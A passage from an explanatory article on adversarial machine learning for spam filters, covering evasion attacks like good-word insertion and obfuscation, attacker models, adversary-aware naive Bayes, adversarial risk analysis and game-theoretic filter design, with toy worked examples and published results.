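# Hardening spam filters before attacks are seen: methods, results and limits

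## What does it mean to harden a spam filter before an attack?

A spam filter is a program that separates unsolicited bulk email from the messages people want. To build most filters, developers gather mail that users have labelled and use a statistical method to find which words and other features indicate spam. Spammers respond by altering their messages until the filter lets them through. Hardening a filter means changing it before a given kind of alteration has appeared in its mail, based on a model or a guess about what spammers will do. Such a change is called a preemptive defense, though some authors write "proactive". The more familiar approach is reactive, which means waiting for the new spam, collecting samples and retraining the filter.

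Spammers send mail to make money. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham put the response rate to spam at 15 per million messages at best, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, and noted that sending costs the spammer almost nothing. Under these conditions, a spammer will put some effort, but not unlimited effort, into a trick that gets more mail delivered. A defense can therefore be worth having even if it only makes evasion less profitable.

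### From a message to a score

A filter begins by cutting a message into tokens, which are mostly words. Graham's filter counted any unbroken run of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs as a token, and it took tokens from the headers and HTML code as well as the visible text. The code for bright red, "ff0000", was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. A later version, described in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), also recorded capital letters and where each token appeared. This raised the vocabulary from about 23,000 tokens to about 187,000 and let the filter distinguish "free" in a subject line, which indicated spam with a probability of 98%, from "free" in the body, which did so with a probability of only 65%. Filters of this type ignore the order of the tokens, and the resulting representation is usually called a "bag of words" (Wittel and Wu, *On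 Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*).

Naive Bayes, the most popular method in early filters, turns the bag into a number by counting. For each word the builder compares how often it occurs in spam with how often it occurs in legitimate mail. The score of a message is then

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects the share of incoming mail that is spam. Every other term is the contribution of one word, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. This is false of real email, but it lets the builder estimate each word separately.

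Logistic regression also assigns a weight to every word and adds the weights up, but its training procedure adjusts all the weights together so that the sum predicts the labels as well as possible. A filter that compares a sum of weights with a threshold is called a linear filter, and Lowd and Meek describe both methods in this form in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005).

Naive Bayes and logistic regression filters can differ a good deal in how exposed they are to attack. Lowd and Meek trained both on 500,000 labelled messages from Hotmail users, with just under 290,000 features. At the same false positive rate, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it relied on more extreme weights. On a scale where a total of -1 gets the median blocked spam past the filter, the most negative weight was -0.13 for naive Bayes and -0.63 for logistic regression.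 One well-chosen word could therefore provide nearly two thirds of the change in score needed to get that spam past the more accurate filter.

### The threshold, and an example in four words

A linear filter calls a message spam when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate message is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a piece of spam, and he wanted every filter to have a setting for trading missed spam against false positives. Experimenters commonly fix the false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam, and set the threshold to match. Lowd and Meek fixed the rate at 10%, a high figure that they attributed partly to users mislabelling their own mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to evade, because a stricter limit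 on false positives requires a higher threshold, which lets spam with higher scores through.

A toy filter has four words in its vocabulary. "Pills" has a weight of +3, "free" +2, "meeting" -1.5 and "attached" -1.2. The filter marks any message that scores above 2.5 as spam.

| What the message contains | Sum | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills", "free" | 3 + 2 | 5 | spam |
| "pills" in disguise, "free" | 0 + 2 | 2 | gets through |
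| "pills", "free", "meeting" | 3 + 2 - 1.5 | 3.5 | spam |
| "pills", "free", "meeting", "attached" | 3 + 2 - 1.5 - 1.2 | 2.3 | gets through |

Disguising one word or adding two is enough to get the message past the filter. If the scores are naive Bayes weights in natural logarithms and half of all mail is spam, they can be read as odds. "Pills" is then about 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and the threshold of 2.5 corresponds to odds of roughly 12 to 1 that a message is spam. The message padded with both good words scores 2.3, or 10 to 1. By the filter's own calculation it is still very probably spam, but it gets through because the builder requires stronger evidence before blocking mail.

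Lowering the threshold to 1.9 would catch both altered messages, but it would also block every legitimate message that contains "free" and none of the other three words, because such a message scores 2.

### Two kinds of alteration

Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, pointed out that a spammer can get past a filter like this only by adding good tokens or using fewer bad ones. Good-word insertion takes the first approach. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail and leaves the sales pitch unchanged. The most common form of the second approach is word obfuscation, in which the spammer disguises a telltale word so that people can still read it. *Uh-oh*, a Computerworld report from a conference at MIT, gave the examples "Vi*gra" and "V i a g r a", which most recipients understand and a basic word blocker may miss. In the toy filter, the disguised "pills" has no effect because the filter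 has no weight for the new spelling.

Both are forms of evasion, in which the spammer changes the message but not the trained filter. Poisoning targets the training data instead. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which adding common words to spam reduced a filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that are spam, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other. The filter had learned to treat common words as suspicious, so it blocked more legitimate mail. Poisoning has its own defenses, which are not discussed further here. Evasion was also more common in practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports that most known attacks on deployed spam filters either obscured spam-like content or added content that did not look like spam.

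### How early filters fared

The first papers on Bayesian spam filtering date from 1998. The better of the two filters they described caught 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail, which Graham considered too many mistakes for most people. His own filter, trained on his own mail, caught over 99% of spam. Statistical filters spread quickly after that, and spammers noticed. At a conference, Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, described eleven tricks he had found while reading spam, including invisible text, words with spaces between the letters, and messages that contained only a picture.

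At first the tricks did little to help spammers. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" one of .9998. The gap was partly due to his correspondence about spam, which brought him legitimate messages with the correct spelling. But hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in a legitimate email, so once the training data includes a few examples, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Graham concluded that a misspelling helps only the first spammers to use it. Random dictionary words did not help much either, because most had never occurred in his mail, good or bad, and so counted as neutral.

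Better-chosen words worked against one of the two filters Wittel and Wu tested. They took a short spam message that both SpamBayes and CRM114 caught and padded it with words from a list of common English words, making 1,000 versions at each length. With 100 added words, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. Adding the original message to the training data only reduced the 943 to 735. CRM114 let none through at any length. The test used a single base message and two filters, and Wittel and Wu called for a larger one, but it showed that an attack's success can depend heavily on the filter.

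Lowd and Meek used Hotmail data to measure how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the best list for each filter, adding 112 words got the median blocked spam message past naive Bayes, and adding 149 got it past logistic regression. This attack required no access to the filter. A spammer who could probe the filter with test messages would need far fewer words.

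Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that he and his colleagues thought Bayesian filters had ended the cat-and-mouse game with spammers, because the filters would learn each new kind of content as users pressed the "spam" button. He says this held for several years. Then spammers began attacking the parser, the part of the program that splits a message into tokens, instead of the statistics. The parser's rules were fixed in advance and identical in every copy, so spammers could find weaknesses by trial and error, and retraining the filter did not remove them.

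By then researchers had started to ask whether a defender could act before an attack. Wittel and Wu noted that there was little work on attacks and that defenders had simply adjusted to each tactic as it appeared. Lowd and Meek complained that most tests of spam filters left out the adversary. They accepted that spammers are too unpredictable for anyone to know a filter's true effectiveness before it is in use, but argued that researchers could still simulate attacks on it, much as cryptographers analyze a cipher. Dalvi and colleagues had gone further in 2004 with a game model in which the filter accounts for the spammer's best disguise.

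### The attacker model

Simulating a spammer requires assumptions about what the spammer wants, knows and can do. The chapter *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) groups these assumptions under goal, knowledge and capability.

A spammer needs a score below the filter's threshold to get a message delivered. If the spammer stops just below it, a small change to the threshold can easily block the message again. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume a spammer who pushes the score as low as possible, which gives the defender a worst case to plan for.

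A spammer may know some or all of the training data, the features, the learning method and the weights, and may have feedback on which messages got through. A spammer with perfect knowledge has the weights. One with limited knowledge knows the features and the method but has to estimate the weights, for instance by training a substitute filter on similar mail. Defenders have to judge how much knowledge to assume. Huang and colleagues advise them to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They also warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic. The training mail is easier to keep private than the algorithm. Graham argued for giving each user a personal filter partly because, if everyone's weights differ, a spammer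 cannot tune a message on one copy and expect it to pass the others.

Capability means what the spammer can change. Spammers control the text of a message completely, but they cannot fully control its route or arrival time, and they cannot control the information that mail relays add on the way. The message must also still sell something. Graham wondered how anyone would write a mortgage advertisement without "refinance", "lenders" or "mortgage", which all had spam probabilities above .96 in his filter.

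The attack budget puts a number on this last limit. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write the spammer's problem as

minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where x⁰ is the original message, x the altered one, g the filter's score, d a measure of how far apart the two messages are, and d_max the budget. For spam, d can simply be the number of words changed. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, allow a separate cost for each feature, which is more realistic, since a disguised word may put off readers in a way that an extra word at the bottom does not.

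In the toy filter, the spammer has to bring the score down from 5 to 2.5 or less. If every change takes the same effort, a spammer who knows the weights starts with the one that lowers the score most. Disguising "pills" lowers it by 3 points, so one change is enough. If a disguise takes 3 units of effort and an insertion takes 1, the easiest way through is to insert the pair of good words, for 2 units. A spammer who can insert only one word and make no other changes fails. The filter is the same in all three cases, so a claim that a filter resists evasion means little unless it states the attacker model.

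### Two cycles

Biggio and colleagues describe the reactive approach as a loop. A spammer finds out which words the filter penalizes and misspells them, writing "che4p" for "cheap". The defender collects the new spam and either retrains the filter, which gives "che4p" its own weight, or adds features that detect the new trick. The spammer then looks for another way past the filter.

Image spam went through several rounds of attack and defense. In 2006 spammers began putting their text in attached images, where word-based filters could not detect it. Defenders extracted the text with character recognition and checked images against signatures of known spam. Spammers defeated both methods by adding random noise to the images. Researchers then trained classifiers on visual features. Image spam later declined, though Biggio and colleagues leave open whether the defenses were responsible, since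 it was also more expensive to produce and send.

In the preemptive cycle, the defender models the adversary, simulates the attacks that follow from the model, measures how much damage they do, fixes the filter, and repeats the exercise on the new version, all before deployment. If the owner of the toy filter expects spammers to insert up to two good words, the simulation produces the message that scores 2.3 and gets through. One possible way to harden the filter is to shrink the weights of "meeting" and "attached" to -0.7 each, so that the same message scores 3.6 and stays blocked. However, if a pharmacist writes to a colleague about a meeting, with a list of free pills attached, the message uses the same four words, so the hardened filter blocks it where the old one delivered it. The fix also does nothing about disguised words. With "pills" misspelled, the original spam still scores 2,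 which a second round of simulation with a wider attacker model would have revealed.

Biggio and colleagues expect a filter designed this way to stay useful for longer and need less attention, because each new evasion should take the spammer more time and skill. They base this on an argument about incentives, not a measurement. They also concede that the cycle doesn't account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary. Their framework helps a defender find and measure weaknesses, but the defender still has to work out the fix for each application.

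### What "before attacks are seen" can mean

A defense can come before an attack in three different senses, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

An attack may be publicly known but new to a particular filter. Any filter that went into service after 2003 faced misspellings and padding that Graham and Graham-Cumming had already described publicly. Even if none had yet appeared in the filter's training mail, its builder could generate examples and train on them. The defender then knows what the attack looks like but may not know whether the artificial examples resemble what spammers really send.

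A defender may also harden a filter against an attack that has only been predicted. In August 2002 Graham reasoned that good filters would leave spammers room for little more than a neutral sentence and a link. The following January, one of the four spams that had got past his filter in a month was of that type. By August 2003 he was seeing such messages regularly, and they made up most of the spam his filter missed. He made the prediction by considering what a filter would still let a spammer do, which is also the purpose of a formal attacker model. A defense built on a prediction is only as good as its assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget.

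The hardest case is an attack that the defender did not foresee. An attack is unforeseen in this sense if the defender's model leaves it out, even if someone else has already thought of it. Graham-Cumming's list included picture-only messages in 2003, yet a defender whose model allowed only for added and misspelled words would have had no answer to the image spam of 2006. Simulations drawn from the defender's own model cannot measure protection against unforeseen attacks, because they contain only what the defender thought of. To measure it, a researcher has to hide one kind of attack from whoever builds the defense, or test the finished filter on spam from later years.

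## Can a filter compute a spammer's best disguise and allow for it?

In the toy filter, a message with "pills", "free", "meeting" and "attached" scores 2.3 and gets through. But if spammers pad their mail, many messages with that score began as spam that scored 5. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) built a filter that allows for this. It computes the disguise that takes the least effort for each possible spam message, then recalculates how likely an incoming message is to be spam if spammers use those disguises. They knew of no earlier systematic method for dealing with an adversary who adapts to a classifier.

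### What each side wants

Dalvi and colleagues treat filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own utilities. The filter's utility U_C depends on its verdict and on what the message really is. In their experiments a correct verdict is worth 1, delivering a spam message costs 1, and blocking a legitimate one costs 10, 100 or 1,000. The spammer's utility U_A is 20 for each spam message that gets through and 0 otherwise. Changing feature i of a message from xᵢ to xᵢ′ costs the spammer Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and these costs add up to W(x, x′) for the whole message. The two sides maximize

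filter: average of [U_C(verdict, truth) − cost of measuring the features]

spammer: average of [U_A(verdict, truth) − W(x, x′)]

Measuring a feature can take a lot of resources in a field such as counter-terrorism but takes almost none in email, so the spam experiments don't test that part of the model.

The filter's utilities also determine its threshold. A naive Bayes filter that maximizes expected utility marks a message as spam when

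P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x) > [U_C(legitimate, legitimate) − U_C(spam, legitimate)] / [U_C(spam, spam) − U_C(legitimate, spam)]

where the verdict comes first in each pair. A penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail gives (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or odds of 5.5 to 1. A penalty of 1,000 gives odds of about 500 to 1. The toy filter's threshold of 12 to 1 corresponds to a penalty of about 23.

Dalvi and colleagues considered computing an equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, but found this intractable in general. They instead studied a game with one move each, in which the spammer attacks an ordinary naive Bayes filter and the filter's owner then responds.

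### The cheapest disguise

A spammer whose message the filter blocks has to close the gap between its score and the threshold. For the toy message "pills", "free", the gap is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Every possible change has a cost and a gain, which is the amount by which it lowers the score. The spammer's problem is to

minimize total cost subject to total gain ≥ gap

with at most one change to each feature. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. If it costs less than delivery is worth, the spammer uses it. Otherwise the spammer sends the message as it is, and does the same with any message that already gets through.

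This is a version of the knapsack problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues make it manageable by rounding scores to whole steps and working through the features one at a time. For each feature, the procedure tries every permitted change, subtracts its gain from the gap, and finds the cheapest way to cover the rest with the remaining features. It stores each intermediate answer to avoid solving the same subproblem twice. The running time grows with the number of steps in the gap multiplied by the number of values the features can take.

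In the toy filter, the gap is 25 steps of 0.1. Inserting "attached" covers 12 steps, and inserting "meeting" covers 15, which is more than the remaining 13. With the earlier costs of 1 for inserting a word and 3 for disguising one, the procedure returns this pair. When the spammer can only add words and every word has the same cost, the simpler method of adding the words with the most negative weights first gives the same result.

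### The filter's reply

The filter's owner can now work out what a spammer would do to each spam message before sending it. The spammer does not touch legitimate mail and does not change the overall share of spam. In the naive Bayes calculation, only the probability of seeing a given message x′ among spam has to change. Its new value is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x′) · P(x′ | spam)

The sum covers every other message x that the spammer would turn into x′. I(x′) is 1 if a spammer who had written x′ would send it unaltered, and 0 if the spammer would disguise it.

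For the toy message that scores 2.3, suppose that one spam message in 50 contains "meeting" and one in 50 contains "attached", independently of the other words. Then for each spam message that naturally contains all four words, 49 × 49 = 2,401 contain only "pills" and "free", 49 also contain "meeting", and 49 contain "attached" instead. The ordinary filter blocks these three kinds of message, which score 5, 3.5 and 3.8. The smallest change that gets each past the filter is to add whichever good words are missing. After spammers do this, the four-word message is 1 + 2,401 + 49 + 49 = 2,500 times as common in spam as before. The odds that it is spam rise from 10 to 1 to about 25,000 to 1, far above the threshold of 12 to 1, so the adversary-aware filter blocks it. That filter also blocks the pharmacist's note about a meeting and free pills, because it contains the same words.

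With a real vocabulary, there are too many possible original messages to list. Dalvi and colleagues shorten the search with two results. First, the easiest disguise contains no unnecessary changes, so an added word can belong to it only if removing that word would push the score back above the threshold. Second, if x′ is the easiest disguise for some original, it is also the easiest disguise for every version of that original with only some of the changes made, provided that changing a feature in two steps is never easier than changing it directly. The filter can therefore undo one change at a time to find the words that could be part of the disguise. Summing over only the originals that are one change away gives a lower bound on the full sum, and this bound worked well in the experiments. In the toy case, it gives a factor of 99 instead of 2,500 and odds of about 1,000 to 1, so the verdict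 is the same.

### What the experiments found

Dalvi and colleagues used two collections of email. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages. They divided each collection into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

They simulated three attacks. In "add words", each inserted word cost the spammer 1 and a delivery was worth 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. In "add length", each inserted character cost 0.1, so the limit was 200 characters. In "synonyms", the spammer could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each. The table shows the results for Ling-Spam. The average utilities follow from the error counts in the paper, and the maximum is 1.

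| Attack | Filter | Spam missed, of 481 (penalty 10) | Utility (penalty 10) | Utility (penalty 100) | Utility (penalty 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ordinary | 94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| add words | ordinary | 481 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| add words | adversary-aware | 93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| add length | ordinary | 477 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| add length | adversary-aware | 94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
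| synonyms | ordinary | 408 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| synonyms | adversary-aware | 164 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

When the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, about as many as the ordinary filter missed with no attack. Those 93 probably looked legitimate without any disguise. Synonyms got more spam past the adversary-aware filter than added words did. On Email-Data, where more than half the mail is spam, the ordinary filter's average utility under attack fell below zero, while the adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam.

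The large differences in the last column depend heavily on one email. With a penalty of 1,000, the ordinary filter blocked one legitimate message, which lowered its average utility by 0.35, and the adversary-aware filter blocked none.

Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to imitate ordinary changes in mail over time. The results were only slightly worse than when the filters were trained on Email-Data. Computing the filter's reply took less than 5 milliseconds per message on average.

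### Plain spam and over-padded spam

The adversary-aware filter blocked one legitimate message in total across the nine combinations of attack and penalty on Ling-Spam. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate than it seems.

Their formula gives the toy message "pills", "free" a spam probability of zero. I(x′) is 0 because a rational spammer would have added two good words, and no spammer would turn another message into this one, since the ordinary filter blocks it. The hardened filter therefore delivers a message that scores 5, and a careless spammer who doesn't know about good words gets through. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated spammer disguised every message that needed it, provided the disguise was worth the cost. The paper reports no result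 for the adversary-aware filter on unaltered spam.

A spammer can also get through by adding more good words than necessary. Suppose the toy vocabulary has a third good word, "agenda", with a weight of -2. A message with "pills", "free" and all three good words scores 0.3. Removing any one of the good words would leave the score at 2.3 or less, which is still low enough to pass. The filter only allows for disguises that add no more words than needed, so the sum is empty and the filter uses the ordinary score. The spammer in Biggio and colleagues' attacker model pushes the score as low as possible, and so could often get past this filter.

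Both failures come from the assumptions behind the calculation. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows all the other's utilities and costs, and that the spammer also knows the filter's weights. They assume that the spammer believes the filter is ordinary naive Bayes, and that the filter's owner can rely on the spammer to find the optimal disguise. Their method also requires training mail that no spammer has tampered with.

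Dalvi and colleagues think the players are unlikely to know each other's parameters in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. A year later, Lowd and Meek objected that the model lets the spammer know too much about the filter. Dalvi and colleagues leave three cases for future work: incomplete information, adversaries who act suboptimally, and a spammer who plans against the hardened filter. They also expect that such filters will always need regular human intervention.

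### Several rounds

The paper includes one experiment in which the spammer keeps adapting. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the current filter's verdicts and computes the disguises that take the least effort against that model. The filter's owner then computes how to adjust the filter for those disguises. On Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words to messages, the adversary-aware filter did significantly better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

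The filter and the spammer never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. In one round, the spammer inserted the words that looked most legitimate, which made them common in spam, so they no longer indicated legitimate mail. In the next round, the spammer stopped using them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again.

Even here the spammer attacks a naive Bayes copy of the hardened filter rather than the filter itself. Dalvi and colleagues justify this shortcut by noting that the two performed very similarly. But filters that agree on almost all the mail in a test can still differ on messages outside it, such as plain spam or spam with more padding than it needs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a spammer who studies the hardened filter itself.

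### Replacing common knowledge with uncertainty

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, kept the idea of summing over possible originals but dropped the assumption that the defender knows the spammer's costs and beliefs. They used adversarial risk analysis, a method that advises one side in a conflict by treating the opponent's decision as a random quantity. The sum becomes

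P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(spammer turns x into x′) · P(x | spam)

and now includes x′ itself, sent unaltered. If the defender knew everything about the spammer, each of these probabilities would be 0 or 1, as in the model of Dalvi and colleagues.

In the toy filter, suppose the defender assumes a 70% chance that a spammer with the message "pills", "free" will add both good words and a 30% chance that the spammer will send it unchanged. The plain message then keeps 30% of its original spam probability, so its odds of being spam fall from 148 to 1 to about 45 to 1, which is still enough to block it. The filter also blocks the padded message, whose odds are at least 16,000 to 1. If the defender were certain that the spammer would add the words, the plain message would get through.

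The defender estimates these probabilities by writing down the spammer's decision problem with a distribution in place of each unknown number. Naveiro and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of values, solved the problem for each, and counted how often each alteration was best. In their spam experiment, the penalty for adding a word ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, and the gain from a delivered message was close to 5. The spammer's belief about the filter's verdict was harder to model, because it depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, which depends on what the defender thinks about the spammer. Naveiro and colleagues stopped this chain at the first step by centering the spammer's belief on the defender's own estimate of the probability that the altered message is spam, and they made the uncertainty around it adjustable.

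The main test used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, described by 54 words. The spammer could add one word. Over 100 random splits of the data, an ordinary naive Bayes filter classified 76.1% of the attacked test mail correctly and missed half the spam. The adversary-aware filter classified 91.9% correctly, missed 17.7% of the spam and blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail.

The filter even did better under attack than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail, mainly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. Naveiro and colleagues attribute this to their simulated spammer being unlikely to leave a message unaltered, since adding a word takes so little effort. Part of the improvement therefore depends on spammers rarely sending unaltered spam.

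They also ran a faster version, which samples half of the possible originals, against a spammer who could add two words.

| Collection | Filter | Correct | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | ordinary | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Spambase | adversary-aware | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | ordinary | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Enron-Spam | adversary-aware | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
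| Ling-Spam | ordinary | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | adversary-aware | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

The improvement is large on all three collections, but blocking 13.2% of legitimate mail is far beyond what Graham thought most people would accept.

Naveiro and colleagues then tested their filter when the defender is wrong about the spammer. They varied the spammer's belief about the filter's verdict and compared their filter with one that treats this belief as known. When the spammer behaved almost as expected, the two filters did about equally well, though theirs did worse if it assumed too much uncertainty. When the spammer's beliefs were far from the assumed value, theirs did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89%, or above 87% when the errors followed a different distribution from the one it assumed. This is direct evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps, but only for one unknown.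 The simulated spammer still only added a single word, as the defender expected.

Allowing for a wider range of attacks takes more computation. If a spammer can change any of n words, there are 2ⁿ possible manipulations, and the filter has to consider the possible originals each time a message arrives. Limiting the spammer to k added words reduces the number of originals to the order of nᵏ. Considering only a sample of the originals saves time but lowers accuracy. In the one-word test, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.5% when the filter considered half the originals and to 84.1% when it considered a tenth. That test covered only one word, whereas Lowd and Meek's attacks without probing the filter took more than a hundred added words.

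The 2018 method also works only with two classes and with filters that, like naive Bayes, model how messages in each class arise. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) extended it to other classifiers, including relatives of logistic regression. Their procedure draws a possible original message, simulates the attack on it, and keeps it if the result matches or comes close to what the classifier received. Close matches become rare when there are many features, so for large problems they simulate attacks during training instead.

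*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes both options. Working backward from each incoming message requires keeping the entire training set available, at least in the method's simplest version, and calculating attack probabilities that may have no formula. The paper therefore concentrates on hardening during training. Its experiments use handwritten digits and two regression tasks, and Gallego and colleagues test on malware and images, so neither paper adds new results on spam.

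## What changes when filter and spammer each plan for the other?

Dalvi and colleagues left open what happens when the spammer plans against the hardened filter instead of the ordinary one. In a prediction game, the owner chooses a filter by considering how the spammer would respond to it.

### Who moves first

Suppose the owner of the toy filter can either keep the ordinary weights or shrink those of "meeting" and "attached" to -0.7 each. In one day, a spammer sends 100 copies of the message containing "pills" and "free", and the pharmacist writes once about a meeting and free pills. The owner loses 1 point for each spam message the filter misses and 10 for blocking the pharmacist. The spammer gains 20 points for each message delivered and loses 2 for each message padded with both good words.

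| Filter | Spam | Owner's cost | Spammer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | plain | 0 | 0 |
| ordinary | padded | 100 | 1,800 |
| hardened | plain | 10 | 0 |
| hardened | padded | 10 | -200 |

The kind of equilibrium that Dalvi and colleagues considered is called a Nash equilibrium. No row of the table qualifies, because in each row one side could gain by changing its choice alone. When the filter is ordinary, the spammer pads, so the owner hardens the filter. The spammer then stops padding to save effort, and the owner goes back to the ordinary filter to stop losing the pharmacist's mail. Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar alternation when they ran their game for several rounds. In this small game, the two sides can reach an equilibrium only if each chooses at random.

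In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice and the follower sees it before choosing. If the owner commits to the ordinary filter, the spammer pads and the owner loses 100. If the owner commits to the hardened filter, the spammer sends plain spam and the owner loses 10. The Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore the hardened filter with plain spam. This outcome depends on the owner keeping the hardened filter in place after the padding has stopped.

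Researchers at the University of Potsdam developed two game models for spam filters. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models the filter's owner and the spammer as choosing at the same time. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has the owner commit first and assumes the spammer then knows everything about the filter. That assumption is pessimistic, because email providers don't publish their filters. But a spammer who can send test messages knows more than the simultaneous game allows.

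### Why the spammer is not the filter's exact opposite

Much of the earlier work treated the game as zero-sum, where one side's loss is the other's gain, so the owner prepares for the most damaging attack. But spammers want profit, and the most damaging attack may not be the most profitable. If padding a message in the toy game cost 25 instead of 2, no rational spammer would do it, because a delivery is worth only 20. The owner could then keep the ordinary filter and lose nothing, but an owner who planned for the worst case would still harden it and block the pharmacist for no benefit.

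Brückner and colleagues give each side its own cost function. In the version based on logistic regression, the two sides minimize

filter: Σ cᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·ẋᵢ)) + (ρ_F / 2) ‖w‖²

senders: Σ cᵢ′ log(1 + exp(w·ẋᵢ)) + (ρ_S / 2n) Σ ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is one of n training messages, ẋᵢ is the same message after the sender has altered it, and yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter has weights w, gives the altered message a score of w·ẋᵢ, and uses a threshold of 0. The factors cᵢ and cᵢ′ set how much each message matters to each side. ρ_F sets the penalty for large weights, and ρ_S sets the penalty for altering a message, which grows with the square of the distance between the two versions.

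The second player represents all senders, including legitimate ones, who also want low scores. Its interests match the filter's for legitimate mail and partly conflict with them for spam. Once a spam message scores well below the threshold, the sender's loss is close to zero and further changes aren't worth making. A zero-sum opponent would keep lowering the score, because doing so keeps increasing the filter's loss.

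In the equilibrium for mail from an email service provider, spammers disguised the average message by adding the equivalent of 22.5 words and removing 31.2. Senders of legitimate mail added 0.7 words to the average message and removed 1.0, although the model allowed them to change more.

### When there is only one equilibrium

If a game has two Nash equilibria, the filter's owner may prepare for one while the spammer plays the other, and either side's losses can then be arbitrarily large. Brückner and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that guarantee exactly one equilibrium. Their 2012 paper replaces a 2009 proof by Brückner and Scheffer, in which Kanzow had found a flaw.

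At least one equilibrium exists if both sides' losses and penalties are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips) and the permitted weights and altered messages form bounded sets without gaps. The toy game fails the last requirement because it has only two filters and two messages, with nothing in between.

For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature. Logistic losses do, because

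log(1 + exp(z)) = z + log(1 + exp(−z))

so the sender's loss on a spam message differs from the filter's only by a straight line. On legitimate mail the two are identical. In addition, the penalties have to be strong enough. When every message counts equally, it is sufficient that

ρ_F · ρ_S ≥ 1

If disguising spam takes little effort, so that ρ_S is small, the owner has to penalize large weights more heavily. Brückner and colleagues point out that this agrees with ordinary practice, since a filter should fit its training mail less closely when future mail will differ from it. The remaining condition holds whenever the effort of altering one message does not depend on how the sender alters the others.

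They tested two algorithms for finding the equilibrium. One computes each side's best reply to the other's current choice and moves both sides part of the way toward those replies. It picks a step that reduces the total amount the two sides could still gain by changing their choices, which is zero at the equilibrium. The other takes a trial step in the direction that lowers each side's loss, measures the slopes of the losses there, and uses them for the real step. Its steps are simple, but it often needs several thousand of them.

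In trials on 400 emails with random starting points, both algorithms reached the same equilibrium whenever the penalties met the condition. They also did so when the product of the penalties was as little as a quarter of what the condition required. With still weaker penalties, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

### The two-level problem

When the filter's owner leads, the spammer's whole problem becomes a constraint on the owner's:

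minimize over w: filter's cost (w, Ẋ)

subject to: Ẋ minimizes senders' cost (w, Ẋ′) over all possible alterations Ẋ′

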